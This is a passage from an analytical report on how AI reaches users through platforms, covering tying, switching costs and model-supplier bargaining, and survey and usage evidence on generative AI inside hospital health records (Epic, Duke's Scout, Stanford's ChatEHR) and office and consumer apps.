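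The result also depends on whether a customer can undo the tie. If customers can add the rival's product to the bundle, tying amounts to giving away the monopolist's add-on, and the extra gain from tying disappears. This is the case for a hospital that gets a summary with its record system but can still install Ambience. Ambience is not shut out, though it has the difficult task of competing with a free product.

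Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, provide another reason to tie. Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2025), in *Tying with Network Effects*, show that a company can then win with an inferior product without committing in advance and without driving the rival out of business. Their example has two customers and no production costs. The following figures satisfy its conditions:

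- The monopolist's office suite is worth 80 to customer H and 50 to customer L.
- The monopolist's chat app is worth 20 to each of them, and a rival's chat app is worth 25.
- Either chat app is worth 10 more to each customer if both use the same one.

If the monopolist sells its products separately, it charges 50 for the suite and earns 100. H would have paid 80, so H keeps a surplus of 30. Both customers choose the rival's app at a price of 5.

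Now the monopolist sells only a bundle, at 55. H gets at least 45 from the bundle (80 + 20 − 55), even if L goes to the rival. The rival's app could give H at most 35, and only if it were free and L used it too, so H takes the bundle. L expects this, and would get 25 from the bundle (50 + 20 + 10 − 55) or 25 as the only user of the rival's app if it were free. A bundle price slightly below 55 therefore leads L to choose the bundle too. The monopolist earns about 110, each customer ends up about 5 worse off, and nobody uses the better app.

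This mechanism depends on customers who will use only one of the two apps. If everyone can use both without extra expense or effort, the monopolist's advantage disappears. Choi and colleagues apply the model to Microsoft's bundling of Teams, its messaging service, with Office, and note that large companies with their own IT departments probably find it easy to run Teams alongside a rival app. The model applies poorly to chart summaries, because a doctor gains little from using the same brand as a colleague. It fits AI inside messaging and office software better, because people share the results.

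### What switching costs do to prices

The discussion so far concerns the first sale. After using one summary tool for two years, a hospital has trained its staff on it and adjusted its templates, which makes it harder to switch. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys how such switching costs affect competition. Sellers usually charge a low price to win the customer and a high one afterwards, which the paper calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

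Suppose a hospital buys a tool that costs 20 a year to supply, and switching to another supplier would cost the hospital 30. In the second year the existing supplier can charge up to 50, because a rival selling at 20 would still cost the hospital 50 in total. Suppliers can foresee the extra 30, so competition for it would push the first-year price down to −10. Over two years the hospital pays 40, which is what the tool costs to supply. Lock-in does no harm in this simple case because suppliers compete to win the customer at the start rather than competing for each year's sale.

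Few suppliers pay customers to take software, however. If the lowest practical first-year price is zero, the hospital pays 50 over the two years and the supplier keeps 10. Farrell and Klemperer give further reasons why early competition often fails to return the later profits to customers. Low prices at the start and high prices later also distort how much customers buy and give them the wrong signals about when to switch. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

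Switching costs can also help new companies. A supplier that has to charge old and new customers the same price may prefer to keep it high and profit from its existing customers, which lets small entrants pick up new ones. Large-scale entry remains hard because it requires persuading the incumbent's customers to leave despite the switching costs.

For AI in health records, the timing of purchases matters more than either effect. Many American hospitals chose their record systems during the federal subsidy programme of the early 2010s. Vendors competed for those contracts on price and features, but generative AI summaries did not yet exist, so hospitals could not bargain over their price. Nor could vendors have offered better terms in anticipation of profits they did not expect. The summaries resemble spare parts or repairs, which Farrell and Klemperer treat as the clearest case of high prices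 for locked-in customers.

Farrell and Klemperer also discuss "shopping costs", the costs of using several suppliers at once. These make it hard to enter a market with a single product, since the customer has to deal with one more company to get it. The integration cost in the buyer's rule is a shopping cost. Companies can raise it deliberately by making their products incompatible, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that dominant companies probably do so too often. They favour public policy that promotes compatibility, but are more cautious where separate systems compete well.

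### Bargaining between the model developer and the platform

A platform vendor that does not train its own model has to buy one. How it divides the profit with the developer depends largely on what each could earn without the other. In John Nash's 1950 model, a standard model of bargaining, each side gets what it would earn if the talks failed, plus half of the extra profit the deal creates.

Suppose an AI feature earns 60 with the best available model. If the platform vendor can switch to a second model, it earns 46 after paying for that model and adapting the feature. If the developer of the best model has a popular app of its own, it can earn 10 by selling directly to some of the same users.

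| Situation | Platform vendor receives | Model developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Only one model is good enough, and the developer has no direct users | 30 | 30 |
| The platform vendor can swap models | 53 | 7 |
| The platform vendor can swap models, and the developer has direct users | 48 | 12 |

When the platform can swap models, the developer loses most of its share, and having direct users restores only some of it. Direct users may also help the developer because users who leave for its app reduce what the platform would earn with the replacement model.

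Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how quickly a platform can swap models. It relied on OpenAI's models until September 2025, when Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude as an option in its Researcher agent and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents (Microsoft, 2025). IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* reports that Claude became the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026, and that Microsoft later made OpenAI's models the preferred choice again. Users kept the same software throughout. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, expects the platform to choose the model more often as the differences between models narrow. A second supplier strengthens Microsoft's bargaining position, but the firm thinks it probably also raises Microsoft's costs.

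*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and owes much of it whatever its customers do. It has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which in the bargaining model means paying them to give up their ability to swap.

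The same prospectus indicates roughly what distribution costs Anthropic. In 2025, 47% of its revenue passed through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. The platforms' fees are about 16 cents per dollar of those sales, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing AI. Unlike with a hospital record system, a business using a cloud marketplace can usually also buy Claude directly from Anthropic. A platform that was the only route to its users could probably charge more.

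Switching models is not always as easy as Microsoft made it look. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that adapts a developer's foundation model for its own users and gets better at this over time. Some of what the company learns, such as which instructions work and where the model tends to fail, applies only to that model family, so a better or cheaper model from another family may not be worth the work of starting again.

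In Xu and colleagues' economic model, the developer of an AI model sets its fee and its openness, which is how much documentation, tooling and other help it publishes. Openness makes the AI model easier to adapt, but some of the published material also helps customers move to a rival. If customers learn little that is specific to the AI model, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave. If they learn more, it keeps the fee high but publishes less, to make leaving harder. If they learn a great deal, it cuts the fee so that they use the AI model heavily and build up experience that keeps them from leaving. A rule that forces full openness can then backfire, because the developer gives up on keeping its customers and raises the fee. This effect can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to another AI model.

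Some of what a hospital learns from using one model remains useful when it switches to another. If doctors have marked 500 summaries for missing allergies and wrong doses, the hospital can use that evaluation set to test any model. Its carefully tuned prompt will probably transfer less well.

OpenAI has a stronger position than most developers because ChatGPT has its own users, about 900 million according to figures used in April in *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). But this audience is less of an advantage in hospitals than it appears, because ChatGPT still depends on the record system for access to patients' charts.

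Direct users also put the developer in competition with its own customers. In Besanson's model, a developer sells access to its AI through an API and runs an app that competes with the companies buying that access. It can give them slower responses, shorter inputs or fewer features than it gives its own app. This pays if

α · m · s₀ · [(1 − s₀) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is the gain from winning over the rivals' users. It grows with α, the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI service, and with m, the developer's profit margin on its own app. It also depends on the market shares of the developer's app (s₀) and of each rival (s). The right side is the API revenue the developer would lose, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival uses the service, η measures how strongly that chance responds to quality, and q is the quality the rival receives. If rivals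 become twice as ready to leave over poor service, the right side doubles, so easy swapping protects companies such as Ambience from their model supplier.

Besanson's model includes only one developer, and his rankings of real companies rest partly on parameter values he chose by judgement, so the inequality is most useful for seeing which conditions matter. It suggests that a record vendor has more to gain from degrading access than a model developer does. Ambience can switch from OpenAI to another model, but it can get an Epic hospital's charts only through Epic's software. If the vendor also earns little from access fees, the right side of the inequality is close to zero. However, Besanson leaves out the Chicago effect. A record vendor that degrades access for good outside tools makes its own record system less valuable to hospitals, and may lose more that way than it gains in AI sales.

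### The case for integration

A native feature can win because it is less work for everyone. The hospital already has a contract with its record vendor, including the privacy terms that US law requires, and has reviewed the vendor's security. Its staff already have passwords and know how to use the software. When something goes wrong with a native summary, the hospital has one company to call. OpenAI's connection to Epic, by contrast, has to be set up separately.

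Much of this saving is a fixed amount per supplier. A security review might take about 200 hours for both a clinic with ten doctors and a hospital with 2,000, so the burden is far greater for the clinic relative to its size. Small organisations would therefore be sensible to take what their platform offers even if nobody had obstructed the alternatives.

Integration can also lower prices. When a developer and a platform vendor each add a profit margin, the final price may be higher than a single company would choose. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, merging the two removes the fee between them and leads to more work on adapting the AI model. The merged company is also committed to its own model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Customers gain on balance when model-specific learning is strong, but can lose when it is weak. Epic faces the same trade-off in training Curiosity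 on its own pool of patient records. It will not have to share the profit or wait for an outside developer, but it will have a reason to keep using Curiosity even if another company's model forecasts readmissions better.

Harm to a rival does not prove harm to customers either. Whinston found that excluding a rival could raise or lower total welfare, because a market with high fixed costs can have too many companies as well as too few. In a reply to a primer by the economist Jean Tirole, Carlton and Waldman agree with him that tying reduces welfare mainly when rivals leave the market or face higher costs and prices then rise, but they think this happens in more situations than he does.

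### Telling efficient integration from exclusion

Both explanations predict that native features will have a large market share, so market share cannot be used to tell which is right. Their predictions differ for access, prices and the pattern of customers.

| What to observe | If integration is simply cheaper | If the platform is excluding rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and screens | Rivals can get the connections the native feature uses, at a price related to cost | The native feature uses connections that rivals cannot get, or get later, without a technical or safety reason |
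| Changes over time | Access improves as standards mature | Access tightens once customers depend on the platform, or after the vendor launches a competing feature |
| A fall in technical integration cost | Better outside tools gain customers | New fees or approval steps cancel the saving |
| Price for a hospital that declines the native AI | The bill falls by roughly what the feature costs to supply | The bill stays the same or rises |
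| Size of customers | Large organisations buy outside tools more often, because they spread the fixed cost | Even large organisations with good engineers cannot make outside tools work |
| Prices after rivals leave | Prices stay low or quality improves | Prices rise |

Antitrust officials discuss the change in access over time by name more than any other sign, calling it "open early, closed late". Besanson and Celani (2026) describe generous early terms that encourage dependence, followed by tighter access or worse service once leaving has become expensive. An investigator can compare the date a vendor changed its access terms with the date it released its own product, which is easier than checking the vendor's motives.

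Some rows are weaker evidence than they appear. A hospital's bill may stay the same whether or not it uses a native feature because supplying that feature to one more hospital costs almost nothing. Even an efficient vendor would then give no refund to a hospital that didn't use it. A vendor may also restrict write access because a badly designed tool could corrupt records. It would be fairer to check whether the vendor requires its own AI to pass the same safety tests as outside tools.

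Besanson proposes a matched-pair audit to measure differences in service quality. The auditor sends identical requests through the developer's own app and its public API at the same time of day, and records the delay, errors and usable length of input. The test runs for months, to distinguish a lasting gap from a busy week, and compares customers on similar price plans. The two routes are never quite alike, since an app may have its own instructions, stored answers or search tools. The auditor has to decide in advance which of these are ordinary product features and which are advantages the developer is withholding from rivals.

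Complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 show why such a test needs a long record. Before Anthropic released its next model in April 2026, software developers reported that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a capacity shortage or a change in customers' requests could have produced the same complaints, and nobody outside the company had the months of paired measurements needed to identify the cause.

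## Surveys of where organisations get their AI

If it is easier for a hospital to get AI from the company that already supplies its records, most hospitals should be doing so. The best national evidence comes from an information technology survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the main trade body for US hospitals. The AHA sends the survey to hospital chief executives and asks them to pass it to whoever knows most about the subject. Recent rounds cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, such as a draft clinical note. They also cover predictive AI, which produces a risk score or category, such as a patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

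### What hospitals reported in 2024

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the survey round that ran from April to September 2024. Of 4,376 non-federal general acute-care hospitals, 2,253 (51.5%) replied, and 2,174 answered the questions on AI. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply, so that the results would better reflect the whole country.

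The American Hospital Association (AHA) asked hospitals whether they or their health system used a large language model integrated into their electronic health record (EHR), and gave ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google Gemini and Nuance DAX as examples. Nuance DAX, Microsoft's ambient documentation product, listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. By this definition, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI and another 24.7% planned to within a year. About a third did not use it and had no plans to.

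Adoption varied widely with the record system a hospital ran.

| Record vendor | Share of hospitals | Used integrated generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 52.3% | 48.8% | 27.1% |
| Oracle Health | 19.9% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| Meditech | 15.8% | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| CPSI/Evident (now TruBridge) | 6.6% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Other | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that Epic's customers were about 81% of the hospitals using integrated generative AI.

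Part of the gap arises because Epic's customers are larger than average, and large teaching hospitals were early users of generative AI. Among major teaching hospitals, 53.9% had it, compared with 25.9% of non-teaching ones. After adjusting for such differences, Everson and colleagues still found Epic hospitals 21.9 percentage points more likely than Oracle hospitals to be using generative AI or planning to within a year. Among hospitals that were either using it or planning to, Epic's customers were only 3.5 points more likely to have started (95% confidence interval −5.8 to 12.7), so there may be no difference. The adjustment may also remove some of Epic's influence, because it controlled for whether a hospital already used predictive AI from its record vendor, which Epic hospitals are more likely to do.

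The AHA asked only about AI inside the electronic health record, so these results don't show what share of hospitals' AI comes through it. A hospital where every doctor used a separate dictation app would have counted as a non-user.

### What changed in 2025

The AHA fixed that problem in the next round, which ran from April to October 2025, by asking one question about AI integrated into the EHR and another about AI that was not. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 2,351 non-federal acute-care hospitals replied, a response rate of 55%, and analyses the 2,203 with complete data.

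In 2025, 77% of hospitals used some form of generative AI. Richwine and colleagues describe this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure of 31.5% covered only integrated tools. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double. That is slightly more than the total of about 56% expected if every hospital that planned in 2024 to adopt them within a year had done so.

The paper reports hospital adoption of predictive AI as 69% in its tables and conclusion but 66% in its results text. The 66% figure is the share of hospitals using both kinds of AI, so the correct figure is almost certainly 69%.

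Richwine and colleagues cite a federal estimate that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their records in 2024, but their own figure for 2025 is 57%. It seems unlikely that so many hospitals switched off their sepsis and readmission models in a year. More likely, some respondents moved tools from one category to the other after the AHA added a second question, or a different mix of hospitals replied. Either way, a change of about ten points between these two rounds means little, though generative AI's rise of about 30 points is much harder to attribute to wording.

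The 2025 figures also allow a direct estimate of how often the record is a hospital's only route to generative AI. Since 77% used it in some form, 61% inside the record and 68% outside it, the groups work out as follows:

- About 52% of all hospitals used generative AI both inside and outside the record.
- About 16% used it only outside.
- About 9% used it only inside.

In 2025, roughly four in five hospitals with generative AI got at least some of it through their electronic health record platform, but only about one in eight relied on that platform alone.

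The AHA survey does not measure how much staff used each channel, because each hospital counts once, whether it has given a summary tool to 22 volunteers, as NYU Langone did, or to every doctor it employs. The AHA also left respondents to interpret "integrated". One respondent might tick the box for a tool that writes notes into the chart, and another for a link that opens a separate program.

### Who makes the tools

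The AHA asked separately who had developed the tools, and hospitals could name more than one source.

| Developer of the tools | Predictive AI, 2024 | Predictive AI, 2025 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's EHR developer | 78% | 74% | 61% |
| A third party | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 48% | 55% | 29% |

*Percentages are of hospitals that use that type of AI.*

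Hospitals most often get predictive AI from their record vendor, but generative AI from outside companies. Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside companies and 61% had tools from their record vendor, so at least 46% had both. The term "self-developed" probably overstates how much hospitals build themselves. Richwine and colleagues think it mostly means that a hospital has adapted a commercial model, for instance by writing its own prompts.

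They attribute the reversal to the data each tool needs. A model that predicts sepsis needs a steady supply of structured measurements from the record, such as temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the record vendor has the easiest access to them. A scribe works mainly from the conversation in the room, so an outside company can build a good one with much less help from Epic.

Timing could explain outside companies' lead in scribes just as well. Ambient documentation was the most common use of AI in the survey, at 73% of hospitals, and outside companies were selling it well before Epic. Epic unveiled its own scribe, now sold as AI Charting, only in August 2025, four months into the survey. If the data explanation is right, outside companies should still lead in scribes in later AHA surveys, but if they lead because they arrived early, Epic's share of scribes should rise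 quickly among its own customers. Third-party predictive AI grew from 51% to 68% of users in a year, which gives some reason to doubt that access to structured data is a fixed barrier, although the change in wording makes that increase uncertain too.

The split by task is sharper than the overall figures suggest.

| Task | Hospitals using AI for it | Source, among those hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting messages for the patient portal | 42% | 77% used only their EHR developer's tools |
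| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% | 67% used only their EHR developer's tools |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% | 73% used only other sources |
| Running a chatbot for patients | 32% | 83% used only other sources |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 54% | 41% used both |

Clinicians read a patient's message, check the chart and send a reply in the record vendor's software, so an outside tool would have to connect to it at every step. A chatbot that helps patients find the right clinic can run on the hospital's website and may never use the chart. For the tasks closest to the record, therefore, the vendor does appear to be the main supplier, and most of the hospitals concerned had no second source.

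### Whether Epic's tools push others out

Richwine and colleagues also compared Epic hospitals with other hospitals, adjusting for size, ownership, finances and other characteristics. Among hospitals using generative AI, Epic hospitals were 42 percentage points more likely to have tools from their health-record vendor. They were about as likely as other hospitals to have tools from a third party (a difference of 0.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to 4.5). As of 2025, Epic hospitals seem to have added Epic's AI to what they bought elsewhere.

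This is some evidence against exclusion, but it is easy to overrate, because a hospital that moved 90% of its doctors from an outside scribe to a native one would still report using both. Most of the replies also cover a period before hospitals could buy a scribe from Epic.

The survey also partly tests the integration-cost theory, which predicts that organisations able to spread a fixed cost will buy outside tools more often. Hospitals belonging to a larger system were 9.9 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use third-party generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 7.2 points less likely than others to use it. The fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins used third-party tools more and their record vendor's tools less. These results fit the theory, but the number of beds, perhaps the most obvious measure of size, made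 no clear difference to third-party use once the researchers had accounted for the other factors.

Hospitals with AI from their EHR developer reported 2.48 more uses, out of a possible 16, than comparable hospitals without it (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 3.03). Richwine and colleagues suggest that tools already present in the workflow may encourage wider use. This is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because hospitals that are keen on AI may both switch on their vendor's features and look for other uses. Other sources of AI were also associated with more uses, with an increase of 1.24 for third-party tools and 1.72 for self-developed ones. For generative uses alone, the EHR developer's advantage over third parties nearly disappears, with 1.16 extra uses for EHR-developed AI and 0.93 for third-party AI, and the intervals overlap.

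Counting uses also favours companies that sell many small features. If Epic supplies tools for portal messages, discharge summaries and nursing handovers, it counts three times, while a company that sells only an AI scribe counts once, even if doctors use the scribe during every visit.

### Third-party tools that run inside Epic

The most serious weakness in the surveys is the ambiguity of "third party". The AHA asked who developed a tool, so a hospital using Microsoft's scribe would correctly answer that a third party did, even though many doctors use that scribe inside Epic. In 2024 the AHA gave Nuance DAX as an example of AI integrated into the health record. In 2025 it listed the product, by then called DAX Copilot, as an example in both the question about integrated AI and the one about non-integrated AI. The 85% figure for third-party generative AI therefore mixes tools that need Epic's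 cooperation with tools that don't.

Microsoft's scribe is too widely used to treat as an exception. Microsoft (2026) reported that its healthcare AI automated 28 million patient encounters between April and June 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives a figure of 30 million for the next quarter and reports that ten health systems had each used the software to document more than a million encounters since January. Epic reported 16 million monthly uses of its Insights summary early in the year, which would come to about 48 million a quarter. The units differ, since one visit produces one note but may involve several looks at a summary. Even so, both products have reached tens of millions of uses a quarter, and a table that sorted tools by developer would list Epic's as native and Microsoft's as third-party.

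Product names add to the confusion. *Suki Launches Standalone AI Dictation Integrated Natively into Epic and MEDITECH Workflows* (Pennic, 2026) describes a dictation product from Suki, which also sells a scribe. "Standalone" here means that a hospital can buy dictation without the scribe. Doctors still use the product within Epic or Meditech, so it is a third-party tool inside the platform.

"Developed by" is also ambiguous when one company's product runs on another company's model. A hospital asked who developed Epic's early summariser would most naturally have named Epic, although the model was OpenAI's.

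| Tool | Likely answer to "who developed it?" | Where clinicians use it | Who trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's early chart summary | EHR developer | Inside Epic | OpenAI |
| Abridge's draft notes | Third party | Inside Epic | OpenAI is one supplier |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, not connected to the record | Third party | Outside the record | OpenAI |
| Stanford's ChatEHR | The hospital | Partly inside the record | Not tied to one company |

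OpenAI's models could appear under any of the survey's three answers, and two tools in the same category can reach the doctor by different routes. The surveys are good evidence that hospitals have a choice of makers, but much weaker evidence about Epic's control of the channel. They probably understate that control, because an unknown share of the third-party tools appear on Epic's screens and depend on its connections. Richwine and colleagues report the answers on integration and on developers separately. The AHA could provide most of the missing evidence by asking, for each task, who made the tool and whether staff open it inside the record.

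Other figures on Epic's AI come from companies with a commercial interest. Epic said in February 2026 that 85% of its customers were live with its generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*. A customer can be a system with dozens of hospitals, and may count as live if one department uses one feature. The same article describes a survey by Redesign Health, a venture firm that invests in healthcare companies, of 112 senior leaders at health systems that use Epic. Of these, 71% called their organisation "Epic-first", though most also said they would consider buying from a start-up. On average they spent 57% of their budget for clinical and administrative software on Epic, but that budget covers far more than AI, so the figure doesn't measure Epic's share of AI spending. More usefully, 74% cited ease of integration as a reason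 for their buying decisions, well ahead of any other factor.

### How many hospitals run on Epic

Epic's influence over the channel depends on how many hospitals use its records system. The usual source for this is KLAS Research, which interviews healthcare organisations about their software. By its count, Epic had 43.7% of US acute-care hospitals at the end of 2025, up from 42.3% a year before. Its share of hospital beds was higher, at 56.9%, up from the 54.9% given in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*. Beds are probably the better measure for questions about patients or clinicians, since an 800-bed hospital employs far more doctors than a 25-bed one.

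Oracle Health is second with 21.9% of hospitals, down from 25% in 2020. Meditech has 14.7% and TruBridge 7.6%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*, Epic added 77 hospitals in 2025 and lost one customer, while Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals. KLAS found that 30% of the Oracle customers it sampled did not have Oracle in their long-term plans, and a further 35% said either that they might leave or that they wanted to but couldn't. Customers who can't leave will see whatever AI Oracle decides to build.

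Few hospitals change vendor in any year. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* counts 164 hospitals affected by a purchase decision in 2025, down from 272 in 2024, and some of those were only moving to a newer product from the same company. KLAS counts signed contracts, so a hospital may be counted as an Epic customer before it is using the software. Oracle has declined for two years to supply a list of its new contracts, so KLAS searched for them independently and warns that it may have missed some, especially at small hospitals.

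KLAS's figure is noticeably lower than the AHA's, in which 53% of hospitals used Epic in 2025. The two organisations may count different sets of hospitals. Epic's customers may also be more willing to fill in the AHA's survey. The researchers' weights correct for size, ownership, region and several other characteristics, but not for record vendor, so any such imbalance would remain.

Epic's share matters because Epic hospitals use more AI. In 2024, 48.8% of them had integrated generative AI, against about 12.5% of all other hospitals. If Epic's true share was 42.3%, as KLAS reported, rather than 52.3%, the national figure falls from 31.5% to about 28%. A similar correction for 2025 would take roughly two points off the 77%. Neither correction changes the overall picture much, but both are larger than the precision of the published figures would suggest.

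### Office software and consumer apps

No survey comparable to the AHA's covers the office suites, phones and messaging apps through which other people encounter AI. Most of the evidence comes from figures that companies announce to investors, and these figures measure different things. A paid seat is a licence that an employer buys for one worker, who may not use it. An active user has used the product at least once in a given day, week or month. Reach is the number of people shown the feature, including those who ignore it.

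| Product | Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Over 30 million | Paid seats | July 2026 |
| All Microsoft's Copilot products | 150 million | Monthly active users | Autumn 2025 |
| AI features across all Microsoft products | About 900 million | Monthly active users | Autumn 2025 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Monthly active users | May 2025 |
| Google's Gemini app | 1 billion | Monthly users | October 2026 |
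| ChatGPT | About 1.2 billion | Weekly active users | December 2026 |
| ChatGPT subscriptions | Over 100 million | Paying users, personal and business | December 2026 |

The three Microsoft figures show how much the choice of measure matters. CIO Dive reported the 900 million and the 150 million from the same earnings call. The 900 million figure is the closest to a measure of reach, because it covers AI features anywhere in Microsoft's products and probably includes many people who never decided to use AI. Only the 30 million seats, a later figure for a single product, show willingness to pay for Copilot specifically.

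Even paid seats have become harder to interpret, because Microsoft now sells a suite called E7 that combines Copilot with security software and a system for managing AI agents. By October customers had bought millions of E7 seats. An employer that bought E7 for the security software would be paying for Copilot too. A count of people using Copilot would resolve this, but *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) points out that Microsoft did not give one in October. Microsoft instead reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Without a starting number, the yearly figure could describe growth from one million to five million or from ten million to fifty million.

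ChatGPT, which people have to seek out, is the largest consumer AI product. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That is more than Gemini's monthly figure, even though a weekly count is the stricter test. Gemini is also growing fast, and gained 350 million users in a year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Google makes Android and builds Gemini into phones that run it, so Gemini's billion users include both people who sought out the app and people who found it already on their phones.

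Meta AI is the clearest example of distribution through a platform, since Meta placed it inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it had one billion monthly users, but that figure is too old to rank against the others. A monthly count also doesn't distinguish people who tried the assistant once in WhatsApp from those who rely on it every day.

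The number of paying ChatGPT users has grown by roughly 70% since February, from about 59 million to 100 million. The February total combines the more than 50 million personal subscribers that OpenAI reported with the 9 million paying business users that Search Engine Land reported at the time. Comparing the new total with personal subscribers alone would make the number appear to have doubled. OpenAI has not said how the new total divides between individuals and employers.

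OpenAI had about 9 million business users in February, and Microsoft had more than 30 million Copilot seats five months later. The comparison is rough because the dates don't match and OpenAI's number has surely grown since, but the office platform seems to have had the advantage when employers do the buying. When people choose for themselves, ChatGPT has so far competed well with companies that own the phone and the messaging app. This fits the buyer's rule, since an individual who opens a free website has almost no integration cost. Many people also use a personal ChatGPT account for their job, and counts of business seats don't include them.

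These totals can't simply be added together or compared as market shares, because one person may have a Copilot seat at work, Gemini on a phone and a ChatGPT subscription at home. Copilot also runs partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so, as in the hospital surveys, the maker of the tool and the maker of the model can be different companies. In October, 90% of Copilot queries used its auto mode, in which Microsoft's software picks a model for each task. If a surveyor asked the employees who typed those queries whose AI they used, most would presumably answer Microsoft.

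## Usage studies and trials of AI built into patient records

National surveys count each hospital once, no matter how much its staff use AI. Usage logs show how much staff use it, and trials can measure whether it benefits them.

### Scout at Duke

Scout is a search tool for patient records that Duke University Health System in North Carolina built for its own clinicians. A clinician types a task, such as "summarize this admission", and Scout searches the notes, laboratory results and medications in several steps before it writes an answer. Each claim in the answer links to its source in the record. Scout uses OpenAI's language models, which Duke accesses through Microsoft's cloud.

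*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 months of Scout's logs, during which 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks. Scout was a separate web application for the first ten months. On 9 July 2026, Duke made it available to clinicians across the health system inside Epic, through a menu or sidebar in the chart. The average number of first-time users per day was 2.9 before that date and 61.0 over the next 29 days.

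It is tempting to credit the move into Epic, but Duke changed several other things at the same time.

| | Before 9 July 2026 | From 9 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use Scout | Trial participants, invited staff and selected specialty groups, 833 people in Duke's access records | 8,306 eligible accounts, mainly doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners |
| What they had to do first | Join a research study, sign a consent form and take training | Take an online course averaging 11 minutes |
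| How they heard of it | Invitation, then word of mouth | A system-wide launch |
| Where they opened it | A separate web application | Inside the patient's chart in Epic |

The course had been open since 1 May, and 835 people had finished it before launch day. Of the 495 people who first used Scout in launch week, 310 did so in the first two days. Many of them had probably been waiting for access.

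It is fairer to compare usage only among people who had access. Of the 833 people Duke gave access before the launch, 84.9% used Scout. Of the 2,671 who had completed the course by 6 August, 77.9% had used it by then, and 84.7% by September. The two groups overlap, and both consist largely of people who wanted the tool. Still, the figures show no sign that putting Scout in Epic made people with access more likely to try it. Most of the jump in new users seems to have come from giving more people access, although some of them may have taken the course because Scout would be in the chart.

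Placement might matter more for whether people keep using a tool. Among those who started early enough to measure, 59.8% used Scout in their second month and 45.9% were using it six months on. Nearly all of that follow-up predates the move into Epic, and the study ended before the July newcomers had a full second month. Use was also rising before the move. Between the weeks of 15 and 22 June, the number of tasks rose by 54.9% and the number of active users by 8.8%.

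Yeh and colleagues ranked Scout users by tasks per day of use, and the top fifth accounted for 59.0% of all tasks. Of that top fifth, 12.1% used Scout on only one day. If they had ranked users by total tasks, the top fifth's share would have been at least as large.

### Access to the data and a place on the screen

A tool built into a health record can read the chart without anyone copying text into it, and clinicians can open it where they already work. In January 2024 Stanford launched SecureGPT, a web application into which staff pasted text from the chart. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copying limited SecureGPT's use, so Stanford built ChatEHR, which loads the record itself and opens in an Epic tab.

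ChatEHR's take-up was slower than Scout's despite the similar placement. Stanford offered ChatEHR to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025 and, like Duke, required training. After roughly three months, 1,075 people had completed the training. About 100 used ChatEHR on a typical day. Duke gained 1,768 new Scout users in 29 days from an eligible group only slightly larger. Duke launched ten months later, with newer models and after a long pilot, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

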